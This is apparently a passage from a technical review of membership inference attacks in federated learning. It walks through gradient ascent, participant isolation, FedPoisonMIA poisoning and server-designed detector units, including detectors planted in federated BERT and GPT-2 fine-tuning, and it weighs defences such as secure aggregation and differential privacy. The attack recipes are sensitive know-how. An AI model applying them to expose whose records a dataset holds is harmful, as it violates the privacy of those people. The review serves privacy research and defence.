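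The attacker gets labelled examples from a shadow model that trains alongside the real participants. In each round, an attacking server copies the shared model and trains the copy on its own data, which is similar to the participants'. An attacking participant can use its own local model as the shadow model, so it doesn't need to train another one. On CIFAR-100, the attack added 32% to total training time for the server and 5% for a participant.

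They compared it with CS-MIA, the loss-series attack from the FedMIA table, which uses only the model's confidence in the true class. Three participants each had 10,000 records and trained for five epochs per round.

| Attacker and dataset | Confidence: accuracy / AUC | Gradient norm: accuracy / AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server, CIFAR-100 | 87% / 0.93 | 89% / 0.95 |
| Participant, CIFAR-100 | 74% / 0.82 | 73% / 0.78 |
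| Server, Purchase100 | 70% / 0.76 | 71% / 0.73 |
| Participant, Purchase100 | 67% / 0.72 | 67% / 0.73 |

Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez take the first row as a sign that gradients are a more faithful signal than confidence, but the other rows don't support this. The two signals should give nearly equal results, because the last-layer gradient norm is ‖p − e_y‖ × ‖h‖ and the first factor comes from the prediction. Zari and colleagues' attack, which uses only confidences, also beat the full Nasr attack on CIFAR-100, though not on Purchase100.

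The gradient norm has the advantage of working on models that predict a number instead of a class, although an attacker could track the loss on those models too. Both attacks also mislabel many non-members as members. On Purchase100, the server's gradient attack identified 94% of members with a precision of 64%, which means it mislabeled about 53% of non-members.

The figures for CS-MIA are lower than those its inventors published. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez checked the original code and found that it shuffled the records differently for each round, so each row of the attack's training data mixed confidences from several records. This would make the task look easier than it is, because a real attacker has only one record. Ten confidences from different members are much easier to recognise than ten from one member, since unusual records average out.

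## Active attacks by gradient ascent and isolation

A passive attacker often mistakes an easy non-member for a member. An active attacker can test such a record by making the model worse on it and then checking whether someone's training repairs the damage. Nasr and colleagues do this by gradient ascent. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient of the loss from the parameters, and the attacker adds it:

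W ← W + γ × ∂L/∂W

L is the loss on the target record, and γ is the step size. A participant carries out the attack as follows.

1. The participant downloads the shared parameters as usual.
2. It adds γ times the target record's gradient and uploads the result.
3. The server averages this upload with the others, so the next shared model has a higher loss on the record.
4. If another participant holds the record, its local training pulls the loss back down. If nobody holds it, no one trains directly against that loss, and it stays high.
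5. The attacker repeats this in every epoch and runs the attack model on the versions it has observed.

A server can add the gradient to the parameters it sends out and then examine each participant's upload. Either kind of attacker can target many records at once.

In one passage, the paper describes the attacker updating the records' "data features", which would mean changing the image rather than the model. This is probably a slip, since the equation changes the parameters. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the same equation, and its co-authors include Shokri and Houmansadr, who helped design the original attack.

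### A one-parameter example

Suppose the model has one parameter w, the loss on the target record is ½(w − y)², and no other record affects w. The gradient is then the residual, w − y. Ascent with γ = 0.2 multiplies the residual by 1.2 each round. Local training with a learning rate of 0.5 halves it, but only if the participant holds the record.

| Round | Residual, member | Residual, non-member |
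| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 2.49 |

Without the attack, the residuals after five rounds would be 0.03 for the member and 1 for the non-member. Ascent widens the difference from 0.97 to 2.41, but the non-member's residual is 32 times the member's in both cases, so the attack would add little if measurements were perfect.

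Gradient ascent helps because real measurements are noisy. Other records also affect the parameters, so members' residuals never settle at exactly zero. If they typically end up around 0.1, an easy non-member with a residual of 0.05 looks like a member. Ten rounds of ascent raise the non-member's residual to 0.31, while local training keeps members' residuals near 0.1. A non-member with a residual of exactly zero would still look like a member, because there is no gradient to add.

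The contrast is probably weaker in a real network, because participants who train on similar records also reduce the loss on a non-member somewhat.

When the server attacked on Purchase100, Nasr and colleagues found, as expected, that the gradient norms of targeted members stayed close to those of untargeted members, while the norms of targeted non-members kept rising. Ascent therefore works mainly by making non-members easier to identify. An attack model trained on untargeted members should still recognise targeted ones, since their gradient norms are similar.

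### Isolating a participant

In the example, the parameters pass back and forth between the attacker and one participant. With more participants, averaging weakens both the attacker's increase in the residual and the reduction from training on the record. Suppose one of four participants attacks with γ = 0.2, and each of the others leaves the residual unchanged unless it holds the record, in which case it halves the residual. If one participant holds the record, averaging the four uploads multiplies the residual by 0.925 per round. For a non-member, the factor is 1.05. After five rounds the residuals are 0.68 for the member and 1.28 for the non-member, compared with 0.08 and 2.49 without averaging.

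A server can avoid this dilution by isolating the target participant. It withholds the average of the other participants' parameters, so that participant keeps training a model that reflects only its own data. The server can also add the target record's gradient to the parameters it returns, as in the one-parameter example.

An isolated participant gets little benefit from federated learning and could lose accuracy as a result. In experiments by Chang and colleagues with 16 participants, federated averaging reached a test accuracy of 88.4% on CIFAR-10, while participants who trained alone averaged 66.8%. On shopping records, the figures were 93.3% and 76.3%. Training alone on little data also increases overfitting, which helps the attacker. The participant might notice that its model is poor if it has another model to compare it with.

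### The original results

Nasr and colleagues tested both methods in the same four-participant federations as the passive attack. The table gives balanced accuracy and repeats the passive results for comparison.

| Target model | Server, passive | Server, ascent | Server, isolation | Server, both | Participant, passive | Participant, ascent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 85.1% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 92.1% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
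| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 79.2% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 87.3% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Texas hospital data | 66.4% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 71.7% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Purchase100 | 72.4% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 69.8% |

Ascent adds about 3 points for the server and 3 to 4.5 for a participant. Isolation adds 3 to 5 points. (The paper's introduction attributes the 87.3% on the DenseNet to isolation, but that figure is for isolation and ascent together.)

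Nasr and colleagues attributed the passive server's weak results on the hospital data and Purchase100 to averaging, which they said had partly hidden each participant's records. The isolation results support this explanation. With isolation, the server did slightly better than the attack on standalone models (69.3% against 68.3% on the hospital data, and 75.3% against 73.4% on Purchase100), although the participants' smaller datasets may explain part of the difference.

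Isolation should make gradient ascent more effective, because other participants' updates no longer dilute it. Only the Purchase100 results clearly show this, with the two methods adding 3.0 and 2.9 points separately but 10.1 together. On the CIFAR-100 models, the combined gain is almost exactly the sum of the separate gains, and on the hospital data it is slightly less.

### Sampling error

Nasr and colleagues tested gradient ascent on only 100 members and 100 non-members. At the accuracies in the table, accuracy measured on a single draw of 200 records has a standard error of 2.3 to 3.3 points, about as large as the typical gain. If the DenseNet's increase from 79.2% to 82.1% came from one such draw, it would be very weak evidence that ascent helps.

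The reported figures are probably averages of several draws. A single test on 200 records can only give multiples of half a percentage point, so it can't give 82.1%. The server's results are averages over the four participants, and if each participant had its own sample, the standard error would be 1.1 to 1.6 points. The server's four gains from ascent are all between 2.9 and 3.1 points, closer together than even that error would normally allow, so the averages may cover more draws than the paper describes.

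Ascent also improved the result in all 12 comparisons, four each with an ordinary server, an isolating server and a participant. This would be unlikely if ascent had no effect. But the size of the gain on any one model is uncertain, and Nasr and colleagues do not report how many members the active attacks find at a low false-positive rate.

### Repeated measurements

In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) reran the attacks with the original code and four participants. Chang and colleagues also used four participants but tested a server that uses gradient ascent without isolation.

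| Experiment | Target model | Attacker | Passive | Active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naseri and colleagues | AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | Server, ascent and isolation | 84% | 91% |
| Naseri and colleagues | Texas hospital data | Server, ascent and isolation | 65% | 71% |
| Naseri and colleagues | Purchase100 | Server, ascent and isolation | 71% | 82% |
| Naseri and colleagues | AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | Participant, ascent | 73% | 75% |
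| Naseri and colleagues | Texas hospital data | Participant, ascent | 62% | 66% |
| Naseri and colleagues | Purchase100 | Participant, ascent | 65% | 68% |
| Chang and colleagues | Shopping records | Server, ascent | 77.1% | 84.9% |
| Chang and colleagues | SVHN (house numbers) | Server, ascent | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Chang and colleagues | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Server, ascent | 79.9% | 80.5% |

Naseri and colleagues' results are within 2 points of the originals, which is good evidence that the published numbers are reproducible, but a rerun of the same code would repeat any flaw in it. They also tried the attack on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit comments. The attack was not effective, and the model did not converge.

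In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the gain from ascent ranges from 0.6 to 7.8 points, so the steady 3-point gain in the original results doesn't carry over to other models. When the server attacked the average of all uploads, which is what a participant would see, the gains were 8.0, 4.4 and 0.3 points. The 8.0-point gain, on the shopping data, is a little doubtful because the paper's text gives the passive accuracy on the average as 80.1% in one place and 74.7% in another. With the higher figure, the gain would be 2.6 points.

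### A stronger attack by participants

*Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes FedPoisonMIA, an attack in which a participant trains on the target records with wrong labels instead of ascending their gradients.

1. The attacker gives each target record a random wrong label and computes the gradient of the loss with that label.
2. It multiplies this gradient by a factor α and adds the gradient of some correctly labelled records, called the mask.
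3. It chooses the mask and α to turn the upload as far as possible from an honest upload. The angle must not exceed the largest angle between any two honest uploads, so that the server does not reject it as an outlier.
4. It downloads the next shared model and calls a target record a member if the model classifies it correctly.

In the last step, the attacker runs the gap attack on the model it has manipulated. The model tends to classify members correctly again because another participant trains on them, but it tends not to do so for non-members.

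Mo and colleagues compared this attack with gradient ascent and with AGREvader, an earlier attack that also uses wrong labels. One of ten participants attacked 150 members and 150 non-members, and the server simply averaged the uploads. The last two columns are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Dataset | Passive | Ascent | AGREvader | FedPoisonMIA | False-positive rate, ascent | False-positive rate, FedPoisonMIA |
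| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas hospital data | 64.3% | 82.6% | 80.4% | 89.7% | 33% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% | 91.3% | 49% | 8% |
| STL10 (photographs) | 61.7% | 80.7% | 79.7% | 90.0% | 27% | 11% |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 63.0% | 82.3% | 88.3% | 93.3% | 33% | 8% |

FedPoisonMIA beats gradient ascent by 7 to 19 points, mostly because it labels fewer non-members as members. If one candidate in ten were a member, about 56% of the candidates it labels as members on CIFAR-10 would actually be members, compared with 18% for gradient ascent.

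Ascent itself gains 15 to 19 points over the passive attack here, far more than in the original experiments. This passive attack uses only the predicted label, whereas Nasr and colleagues started from a trained attack model that already used losses, gradients and known members. Ascent therefore seems most useful to an attacker who has no known members to train on.

Wrong labels have an advantage over ascent on easy non-members. The last-layer gradient is proportional to ‖p − e_y‖, which was 0.024 in the earlier example of a record classified with 98% confidence, so ascent barely moves the model on such a record at first. A wrong label makes this factor 57 times as large, at 1.39. This fits the lower false-positive rates, but it can't be the whole explanation, because AGREvader also uses wrong labels and beat ascent on only one of the four datasets.

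The choice of mask also affects accuracy. On the hospital data, Mo and colleagues measured 88.4% accuracy when they searched for the best masking records and 77.1% when they chose them at random. A server that simply averages doesn't reject any uploads, so hiding can't account for this difference. The search favors a large angle from the honest uploads, so the mask may strengthen the push as well as disguise it.

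The comparison also unrealistically favors the attacker. Mo and colleagues report each attack's accuracy in its best round, which a real attacker could not identify without already knowing which records were members. Training lasted 800 epochs, and random guessing on 300 records would score about 59% in the best of 800 independent rounds. Successive rounds are far from independent, so the true inflation is smaller, but it affects every attack in the table.

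The attacker also knows every honest participant's gradient in these experiments. In practice only the server would have these gradients, and it could use them for a passive attack. Mo and colleagues ran a more realistic test on the hospital data, in which 10 of 50 participants attacked together and knew only their own gradients. FedPoisonMIA was right 84.3% of the time, ascent 77.3% and the passive attack 58.7%. The 7-point lead over ascent is the best estimate of what a group of real participants might gain by using FedPoisonMIA instead.

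### Damage to the shared model

Gradient ascent is meant to make the model worse on some records, so it could also lower the model's accuracy on others. Nasr and colleagues say their active attacks succeed "even when the global model achieves high prediction accuracies", but they do not report the accuracy of any model under attack. Naseri and colleagues give a single accuracy for each undefended model, so their results do not show how much the attack lowers accuracy either.

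Mo and colleagues measured test accuracy during each attack in the experiments from the previous table. The passive attack doesn't alter training, so its column is the baseline.

| Dataset | Passive | Ascent | FedPoisonMIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas hospital data | 57.9% | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.5% | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| STL10 | 54.5% | 53.6% | 51.6% |
| FER2013 | 56.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% |

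The accuracy loss is at most 3 points, which other participants could easily miss. But these models are not very accurate to begin with, and averaging over ten participants dilutes the attacker's upload.

The damage can be much greater without that dilution. Mo and colleagues also tested a server that updates the model as soon as each upload arrives. With this server, ascent reduced test accuracy on STL10 from 67.6% to 51.9%. The attack was still no more accurate than the passive attack (61.3% against 62.0%). When the server itself attacks by ascent, its changes are not diluted either, but it can limit the damage by keeping an unaltered copy of the shared model and sending the altered parameters only to its target.

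### More participants and more targets

A participant's attack weakens as the federation grows. With 30 participants instead of four, the residuals in the one-parameter example would be 0.95 for a member and 1.03 for a non-member after five rounds. A larger γ strengthens the push, but the member's residual also rises if the push exceeds the repair. When Mo and colleagues went from 8 to 30 participants with a single attacker, the attacks became less accurate overall. Attackers who control more participants can make up for this. When three of ten participants were malicious, FedPoisonMIA was nearly 100% accurate on the hospital data, compared with about 90% for the other attacks. Nasr and colleagues varied the number of participants only for the passive attack.

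More targets also make the attack less accurate. In Mo and colleagues' experiments, accuracy gradually declined as the number of target records rose from 100 to 500. One likely reason is that similar records have similar gradients. When a participant's training lowers the loss on a member after the attacker has raised it, it also partly lowers the loss on similar non-members.

Someone with 10,000 candidates would therefore have to test them in small groups, spending several rounds on each group. *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2023) explores another option, in which the server sends a participant parameters constructed to reveal whether one particular record is in the participant's data.

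## Active attacks with parameters designed by the server

With gradient ascent, the attacker has to wait to see the effect of local training. A server can get a faster and clearer answer by designing some of the parameters so that one part of a participant's gradient is zero unless the target record is in the participant's data. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues built such an attack in *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2023). It takes one round and is almost always right if participants add no noise.

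### A unit that responds to one record

Many networks use hidden units with the ReLU function, which outputs max(0, *a*), where *a* is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If *a* is negative for a record, the output is zero and stays zero when the weights change slightly, so that record's gradient for those weights is exactly zero. Suppose *a* is positive only for the target record. The average gradient that the participant uploads for its batch then has non-zero entries for this unit if and only if the batch contains the target.

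This largely avoids the dilution that limits passive attacks, because the other records contribute nothing to the entries that the server reads. Even a very small value in those entries is therefore informative.

A unit in the first layer can't single out a record in this way. Its weighted sum at the target t is halfway between its sums at t + c and t − c, for any small change c, so if the sum is positive at t, it must be positive for at least one of these neighbours. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues therefore use a unit in the second of two fully connected layers. The server trains it as a small classifier, with the target record labelled 1 and other records from the same distribution labelled 0.

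The server can also write down suitable weights without any training. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning*, had already described a unit that computes

max(0, τ − Σ |x_j − t_j|)

The sum is the distance between a record x and the target t, and τ is a small tolerance. With τ = 0.1, the target gives 0.1 and a record at distance 3 gives 0.

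### Results without noise

Nguyen, Lai and colleagues tested their attack on CelebA (photographs of celebrities), ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with batches of 20, 64 and 100 images. A pre-trained network turned each image into 512 features, and the server altered 1,000 units in the first layer after that network and one unit in the second. Balanced accuracy was close to 100% on all three datasets. Even five first-layer units were enough, although the server needed 3,585 epochs to train them on CelebA, compared with 297 for 2,000 units.

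Pichler and colleagues made no errors in telling members from non-members when participants held between 32 and 8,192 images. Each setting had 400 runs, half of them with non-members, which is too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 1%. Better evidence is that the parameter the server checks did not change at all for non-members and clearly changed for every member.

The detector compares only four features of an image. With one feature, it wrongly classified about 90% of non-members as members on CIFAR-10. The few failures in exploratory runs all came from duplicates or near-duplicates, such as the 14 duplicated images in the CIFAR-100 training set.

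### Attacking through local noise

Under local differential privacy, each participant randomly alters its records before computing gradients, and a smaller ε means more noise. The altered target may no longer activate the unit. The server can instead train the unit on many noisy copies of the target, but it has to know the noise mechanism and ε. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues think this is realistic because participants usually rely on the server to choose both.

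Their main tests use BitRand, a mechanism that converts features to binary digits and randomly flips some of them. The attack was about 99% accurate when ε was 9 or more, and at least 77% accurate on every dataset when ε was 5 or more. When ε was 3 to 4, it was at least 67% accurate on CelebA, 62% on CIFAR-10 and 58% on ImageNet. They describe the model's accuracy on its ordinary task as acceptable when ε is 5 or more and severely damaged when ε is 1 to 2.

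The weaker results would be of little use to an attacker with many candidates. On ImageNet at ε of 4 or less, the attack wrongly flagged more than half of the non-members as members. If one candidate in ten were a member, at most 18% of the candidates it flagged would be members, even if it found every member.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) report in *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* that, on CIFAR-10 with BitRand, keeping a hand-written detector's accuracy below 80% reduced the model's accuracy by at least 20%. They also prove that no attack on data with ε-local differential privacy can be right more than e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. To cap every attack at 60%, ε would have to be about 0.4, well below the values at which BitRand already severely damaged the model.

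This cap casts doubt on the most alarming result in the 2023 paper. With a second mechanism, OME, the attack was about 90% accurate on CelebA and CIFAR-10 and over 95% accurate on ImageNet, at every ε from 1 to 10. But the cap at ε = 1 is 73%, so OME cannot be providing the protection that ε = 1 is supposed to guarantee.

The formula for OME suggests why. It divides ε by the number of binary digits, which is at least 512 here, so raising ε from 1 to 10 changes the relevant factor by less than 2%. A separate constant, α, sets most of the noise. This also explains why the accuracy of both the attack and the model changed little with ε. The OME results are therefore evidence against OME rather than evidence that the attack defeats strong local differential privacy.

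A participant could add noise to its gradient instead of its records. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues reply that the server can repeat the attack and average the results, and estimate that this takes fewer than 100 rounds when ε is 8 or more per round. However, every round adds to the total ε, so the participant has much weaker protection after 100 rounds than after one.

### What the guarantee of success assumes

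Nguyen, Lai and colleagues call their attack certified. The certificate requires the unit's average output, before the final ReLU, to be above zero for noisy copies of the target and at or below zero for other records. The server estimates these averages by simulation and adds a margin for sampling error. With 4,000 noisy copies and a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁸, the margin is about 5% of the output's range.

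They report that the condition holds for ε above 1, where the attack is far from certain to succeed. Even when the average is above zero, some noisy copies can give negative values. If the values for the target are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, a single copy activates the unit only about 60% of the time.

False alarms also become more likely as the batch grows. If each non-target record has a 1% chance of activating the unit, the chance of a false alarm is 18% for a batch of 20 and 63% for a batch of 100. The certificate is therefore a check that the server has trained a useful unit, and the measured accuracy is a better guide to the risk.

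The guarantee also assumes that the server's sample resembles the participant's data, that the participant returns its own gradient from a single step, and that the record is in the batch the participant uses in that round.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the accuracy itself. For a mechanism that reports one of k possible values, and reports the true one with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1), a detector's balanced accuracy on a batch of n records is at least

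½ × (1 + (e^ε − n) / (e^ε + k − 1))

The bound accounts for noise that changes the target into something else and noise that turns another record into the target. With n = 64 and k = 1,000, it guarantees 87% at ε = 8 and 62% at ε = 6, but at ε = 4 it guarantees nothing better than guessing.

### Federated language models

Participants who fine-tune a language model together usually freeze most of its parameters and train a small added part. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as an obstacle for a passive server because it leaves fewer gradients to inspect. A dishonest server that can choose the trainable weights needs only a few gradients.

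Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Federated Large Language Models*, placed hand-written detectors in the trainable layers of five language models from 2018 and 2019. One kind uses fully connected layers to measure distance, as above, and is always right on unaltered data if τ is smaller than the distance between any two different inputs. The other uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different words. One part of the attention layer ignores the target word's representation and another does not, so their outputs differ noticeably only when the target is present.

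The table gives accuracy for BERT and GPT-2 with batches of 40 texts. The results with noise are averages over four mechanisms.

| Attack | No noise | ε = 10 | ε = 7.5 | ε = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance, whole text | 100% / 100% | 94% / 96% | 84% / 86% | 67% / 66% |
| Distance, one token | 100% / 100% | 87% / 91% | 72% / 76% | 57% / 57% |
| Attention | 96% / 86% | 69% / 63% | 62% / 54% | 52% / 51% |
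| Trained unit, whole text | 94% / 78% | 68% / 66% | 57% / 58% | 55% / 55% |

The result in the first row is hard to achieve in practice. For a text of 24 tokens (words or parts of words), the detector needs about 680 million weights, roughly six times as many as BERT has, and no one would add a layer that large to reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning. The one-token version is more realistic, with about 1.2 million weights. It can still identify a text because the model's representation of each token also depends on the words around it.

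The attacks' accuracy depends on the type of noise as well as on ε. When Nguyen, Vu and colleagues attacked BERT at ε = 6, the distance detector was 99% accurate against one mechanism and 81% accurate against another. The attention attack was 86% accurate against the first and 54% accurate against the second.

They also extended the attention attack to image models. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy approached 100% at ε = 3 and above, although the noise at ε = 3 already hurt the model considerably. This accuracy exceeds the 95% cap for ε = 3, probably because the participant adds noise to each of an image's 49 patches separately, which gives the whole image weaker protection than ε = 3.

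### Comparison with gradient ascent

| | Gradient ascent | Trained unit | Hand-written distance detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Nasr and colleagues | Nguyen, Lai and colleagues | Pichler and colleagues; Vu and colleagues |
| Rounds | Repeated every epoch | One | One |
| Attacker | Participant or server | Server | Server |
| Data needed besides the target | Known members and non-members | Records from the same distribution | None |
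| Model needed | Any that trains by gradient descent | Two suitable fully connected layers | Two suitable fully connected layers |
| Server's accuracy without noise | 82.1%, or 87.3% with isolation (DenseNet) | Close to 100% | 100% |

The requirement of two fully connected layers suits fine-tuning on top of a frozen network, but it excludes many image classifiers, which have only one such layer, at the end. A server could add layers, but Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, point out that this is easy to notice, and that standard software often rejects or ignores parameters for layers that the participant's model lacks. *No More Guessing* (2026), which uses designed parameters to reconstruct training data, accordingly assumes that the server cannot change the architecture. It also assumes that participants use the parameters they receive without checking them.

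Researchers disagree about how easily a participant could spot designed parameters. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues show that their altered weights have much the same distribution as ordinary ones, and conclude that participants can't detect the attack from that distribution. But a participant could still run its own records through the model and look for a unit that responds to only one of them, although some units in ordinary models may do this too.

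Hand-written detectors are much easier to recognise. Their weights follow a simple pattern of 1s and −1s, and their biases contain the target's features. Pichler and colleagues also set most of the other weights in the final layers to zero, so the model can't do its ordinary task. They reply that users rarely control the software on their devices, which is often written by the company running the server.

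Wang and Li also argue that several steps of local training overwrite parameters that a server has optimised for an attack. Their evidence comes from data reconstruction, but the argument could apply to the trained unit, which Nguyen, Lai and colleagues tested with a single gradient. The argument doesn't apply to Pichler and colleagues' detector, which still made no errors after four epochs of 128 batches. If no record activates the detector, training leaves its parameters unchanged.

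### Leakage from the protocol and from memorisation

Gradient ascent depends on participants fitting their own records closely, so overfitting should help it. An attack with designed parameters does not depend on the participant's model overfitting, because the only overfitting is in the unit that the server fits to the target before the participant does anything. Pichler and colleagues gave the feature-extraction layers random weights, so their network had learned nothing from anyone's data, and the attack still worked.

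A successful attack of this kind therefore shows what the protocol lets a dishonest server find out, not what an honestly trained model remembers. Collecting more data or stopping training early can reduce memorisation but would not prevent this attack. Randomly cropping images might prevent it, but only because the participant would then train on an altered copy of the target.

Membership here also means only that a record was in the data a participant used in one round. If the server then discards that participant's update, the record never affects the final model. Pichler and colleagues imagine police asking a phone manufacturer which customer has a certain photograph from a kidnapping case. The manufacturer could answer by sending designed parameters to each phone, without producing a useful model.

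A hospital that wants to know whether its published model exposes patients should therefore test that model with attacks on honestly trained parameters. If it is deciding whether to join a federation, it also has to consider attacks by the server, because a low score for a passive attack would not show that its records are safe from a server that designs the parameters.

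## Defences, detection and auditing

Some services defend against membership inference by rounding their output probabilities or returning only the predicted label. This does not protect against an attacker who has the model's parameters and can compute the exact probabilities.

Regularisation and more training data make the model treat members and non-members more alike, so they can help whatever access the attacker has. Stronger measures against overfitting cut the share of CIFAR-10 members that the likelihood ratio attack detects from 10.3% to 2.7%. Leino and Fredrikson's white-box attack, which compares the target's weights with those of a second model, was harder to stop. Dropout barely changed the attack's accuracy in most cases, although it raised the CIFAR-100 model's test accuracy from 26% to 31%. More data helped, and the attack's advantage was under 4 points on the full census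 dataset. Neither regularisation nor more data guarantees protection or stops a server that designs the model's parameters.

### Secure aggregation

In federated learning, secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the uploads. Participants add random masks that cancel out in the sum, so the model loses no accuracy. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) calls the method indispensable but notes that it gives weaker guarantees than differential privacy.

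Secure aggregation weakens the passive server attack more than the other attacks of Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr. On the AlexNet, the server's accuracy would fall from 85% to about 73%, which is what a participant reached. It may fall slightly lower because the server, unlike a participant, has no upload of its own to subtract. The server's isolation attack also fails, since it needs the isolated participant's individual upload. Secure aggregation does not weaken attacks by participants. *FPLIER* (2026) treats secure aggregation and differential privacy as complementary, because only differential privacy limits what people can infer from the average or the released model.

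All this assumes that the server follows the protocol. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) shows that a malicious server can extract information about one participant's data as if secure aggregation were not there, regardless of the number of participants or the strength of the cryptography. *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning*, by Gomes, Mendes and Vilela, points out that the attack with a trained unit doesn't need to bypass secure aggregation. The sum of the uploads still shows whether anyone trained on the target record, though not who.

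### Differential privacy as a limit on every attack

Differential privacy limits all attacks, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The output of M is the whole parameter vector, so the guarantee covers white-box attackers. Let S be all the parameter vectors for which an attacker would say "member", and suppose that D contains the target record and D′ does not. The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate. With δ = 0,

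TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR

Applying the definition to the verdict "non-member" gives

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR)

Balanced accuracy is highest when both inequalities hold with equality. Its maximum is e^ε / (1 + e^ε), the same cap as under local differential privacy. This is 73% at ε = 1, 98% at ε = 4 and 99.97% at ε = 8. The cap holds even for an attacker who knows every other training record, knowledge that the inverse-Hessian attack requires.

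Developers usually get a differential privacy guarantee by training with DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. It scales any per-record gradient longer than a limit C down to length C, then adds Gaussian noise to the batch's average gradient. The scaling limits how far one record can move the parameters, and the noise hides movements of that size.

The cap allows for the worst algorithm with a given ε, and normally distributed noise protects better than that. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, use a second measure, μ. The best possible attack then has to distinguish two normal distributions whose means are μ standard deviations apart. This is the same separation as in the analysis of passive attacks, so accuracy can't exceed Φ(μ/2). The two measures are related by

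δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

The table gives the resulting limits for δ = 0.00001. The calculation leaves out the random choice of batches, so the limits are only approximate for real training runs.

| ε | Cap on accuracy from ε alone | μ | Cap with normal noise | Most members an attack can find at 0.1% false positives, normal noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 55% | 0.2% |
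| 8 | 99.97% | 1.67 | 80% | 8% |
| 16 | over 99.99% | 2.9 | 93% | 43% |

An ε of 8 therefore means more than the simple cap suggests, but it still leaves room for a damaging attack.

### Tests and the cost in accuracy

Leino and Fredrikson ran their attack against models trained with DP-SGD. At ε = 16, the attack was sometimes about as accurate as it was against unprotected models. On the breast cancer, diabetes and face datasets, this setting gave less protection than dropout and made the models worse. Smaller values of ε quickly weakened the attack, but most of the models lost much of their accuracy.

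| Dataset | Test accuracy, no defence | ε = 16 | ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German credit | 70% | 70% | 66% |
| Breast cancer | 94% | 81% | 68% |
| Faces | 84% | 46% | 12% |
| MNIST | 97% | 33% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 9% | 10% |

The worst of these results probably reflect poor tuning, since 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is no better than guessing. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that the best private CIFAR-10 models had reached about 60% accuracy at ε = 1 and over 80% at ε = 8 by 2022. Models trained without privacy protection exceed 99%.

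More recently, *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) trained a network on 10,000 Texas hospital records and attacked it using the loss. Without differential privacy, test accuracy was 53% and the attack's AUC was 0.79. At ε = 8 these fell to 42% and 0.55, and at ε = 1 to 21% and 0.52. So ε = 8 removed most of the measured leakage but lowered accuracy by 11 points. A better attack might find more leakage, because this one is simple and Gaussian noise at ε = 8 permits an AUC of up to about 0.88.

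### Protecting a record or a participant

These guarantees cover one record, which may be less than a person expects. In the Texas data, a patient with four hospital stays has four records, so a guarantee of ε = 1 per record becomes ε = 4 for the patient, and the simple cap rises from 73% to 98%.

Participant-level privacy requires the output to change little when all of a participant's data is added or removed, so the noise has to hide a whole upload. Moderate noise may be enough with 10,000 phones, where each upload is a ten-thousandth of the average, but with five hospitals each upload is a fifth of it. When Kuehne-Schlinkert tried participant-level noise with five organisations, training diverged. A federation of a few hospitals may therefore have to settle for protecting individual records, which doesn't hide what a hospital's patients have in common.

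### A coalition of participants

*United We Defend* (January 2026) proposes CoFedMID, a defence for federations where only some participants want protection. Those participants form a coalition.

1. In each round, each of them trains only on its records from certain classes. The coalition as a whole covers every class, but each participant's share shrinks over time.
2. In later rounds, each adds back some of the records it left out, choosing those that most improve the model and discouraging overconfident predictions on them.
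3. They add noise to the last layers of their uploads. The noise cancels out when the server averages, much like the masks in secure aggregation.

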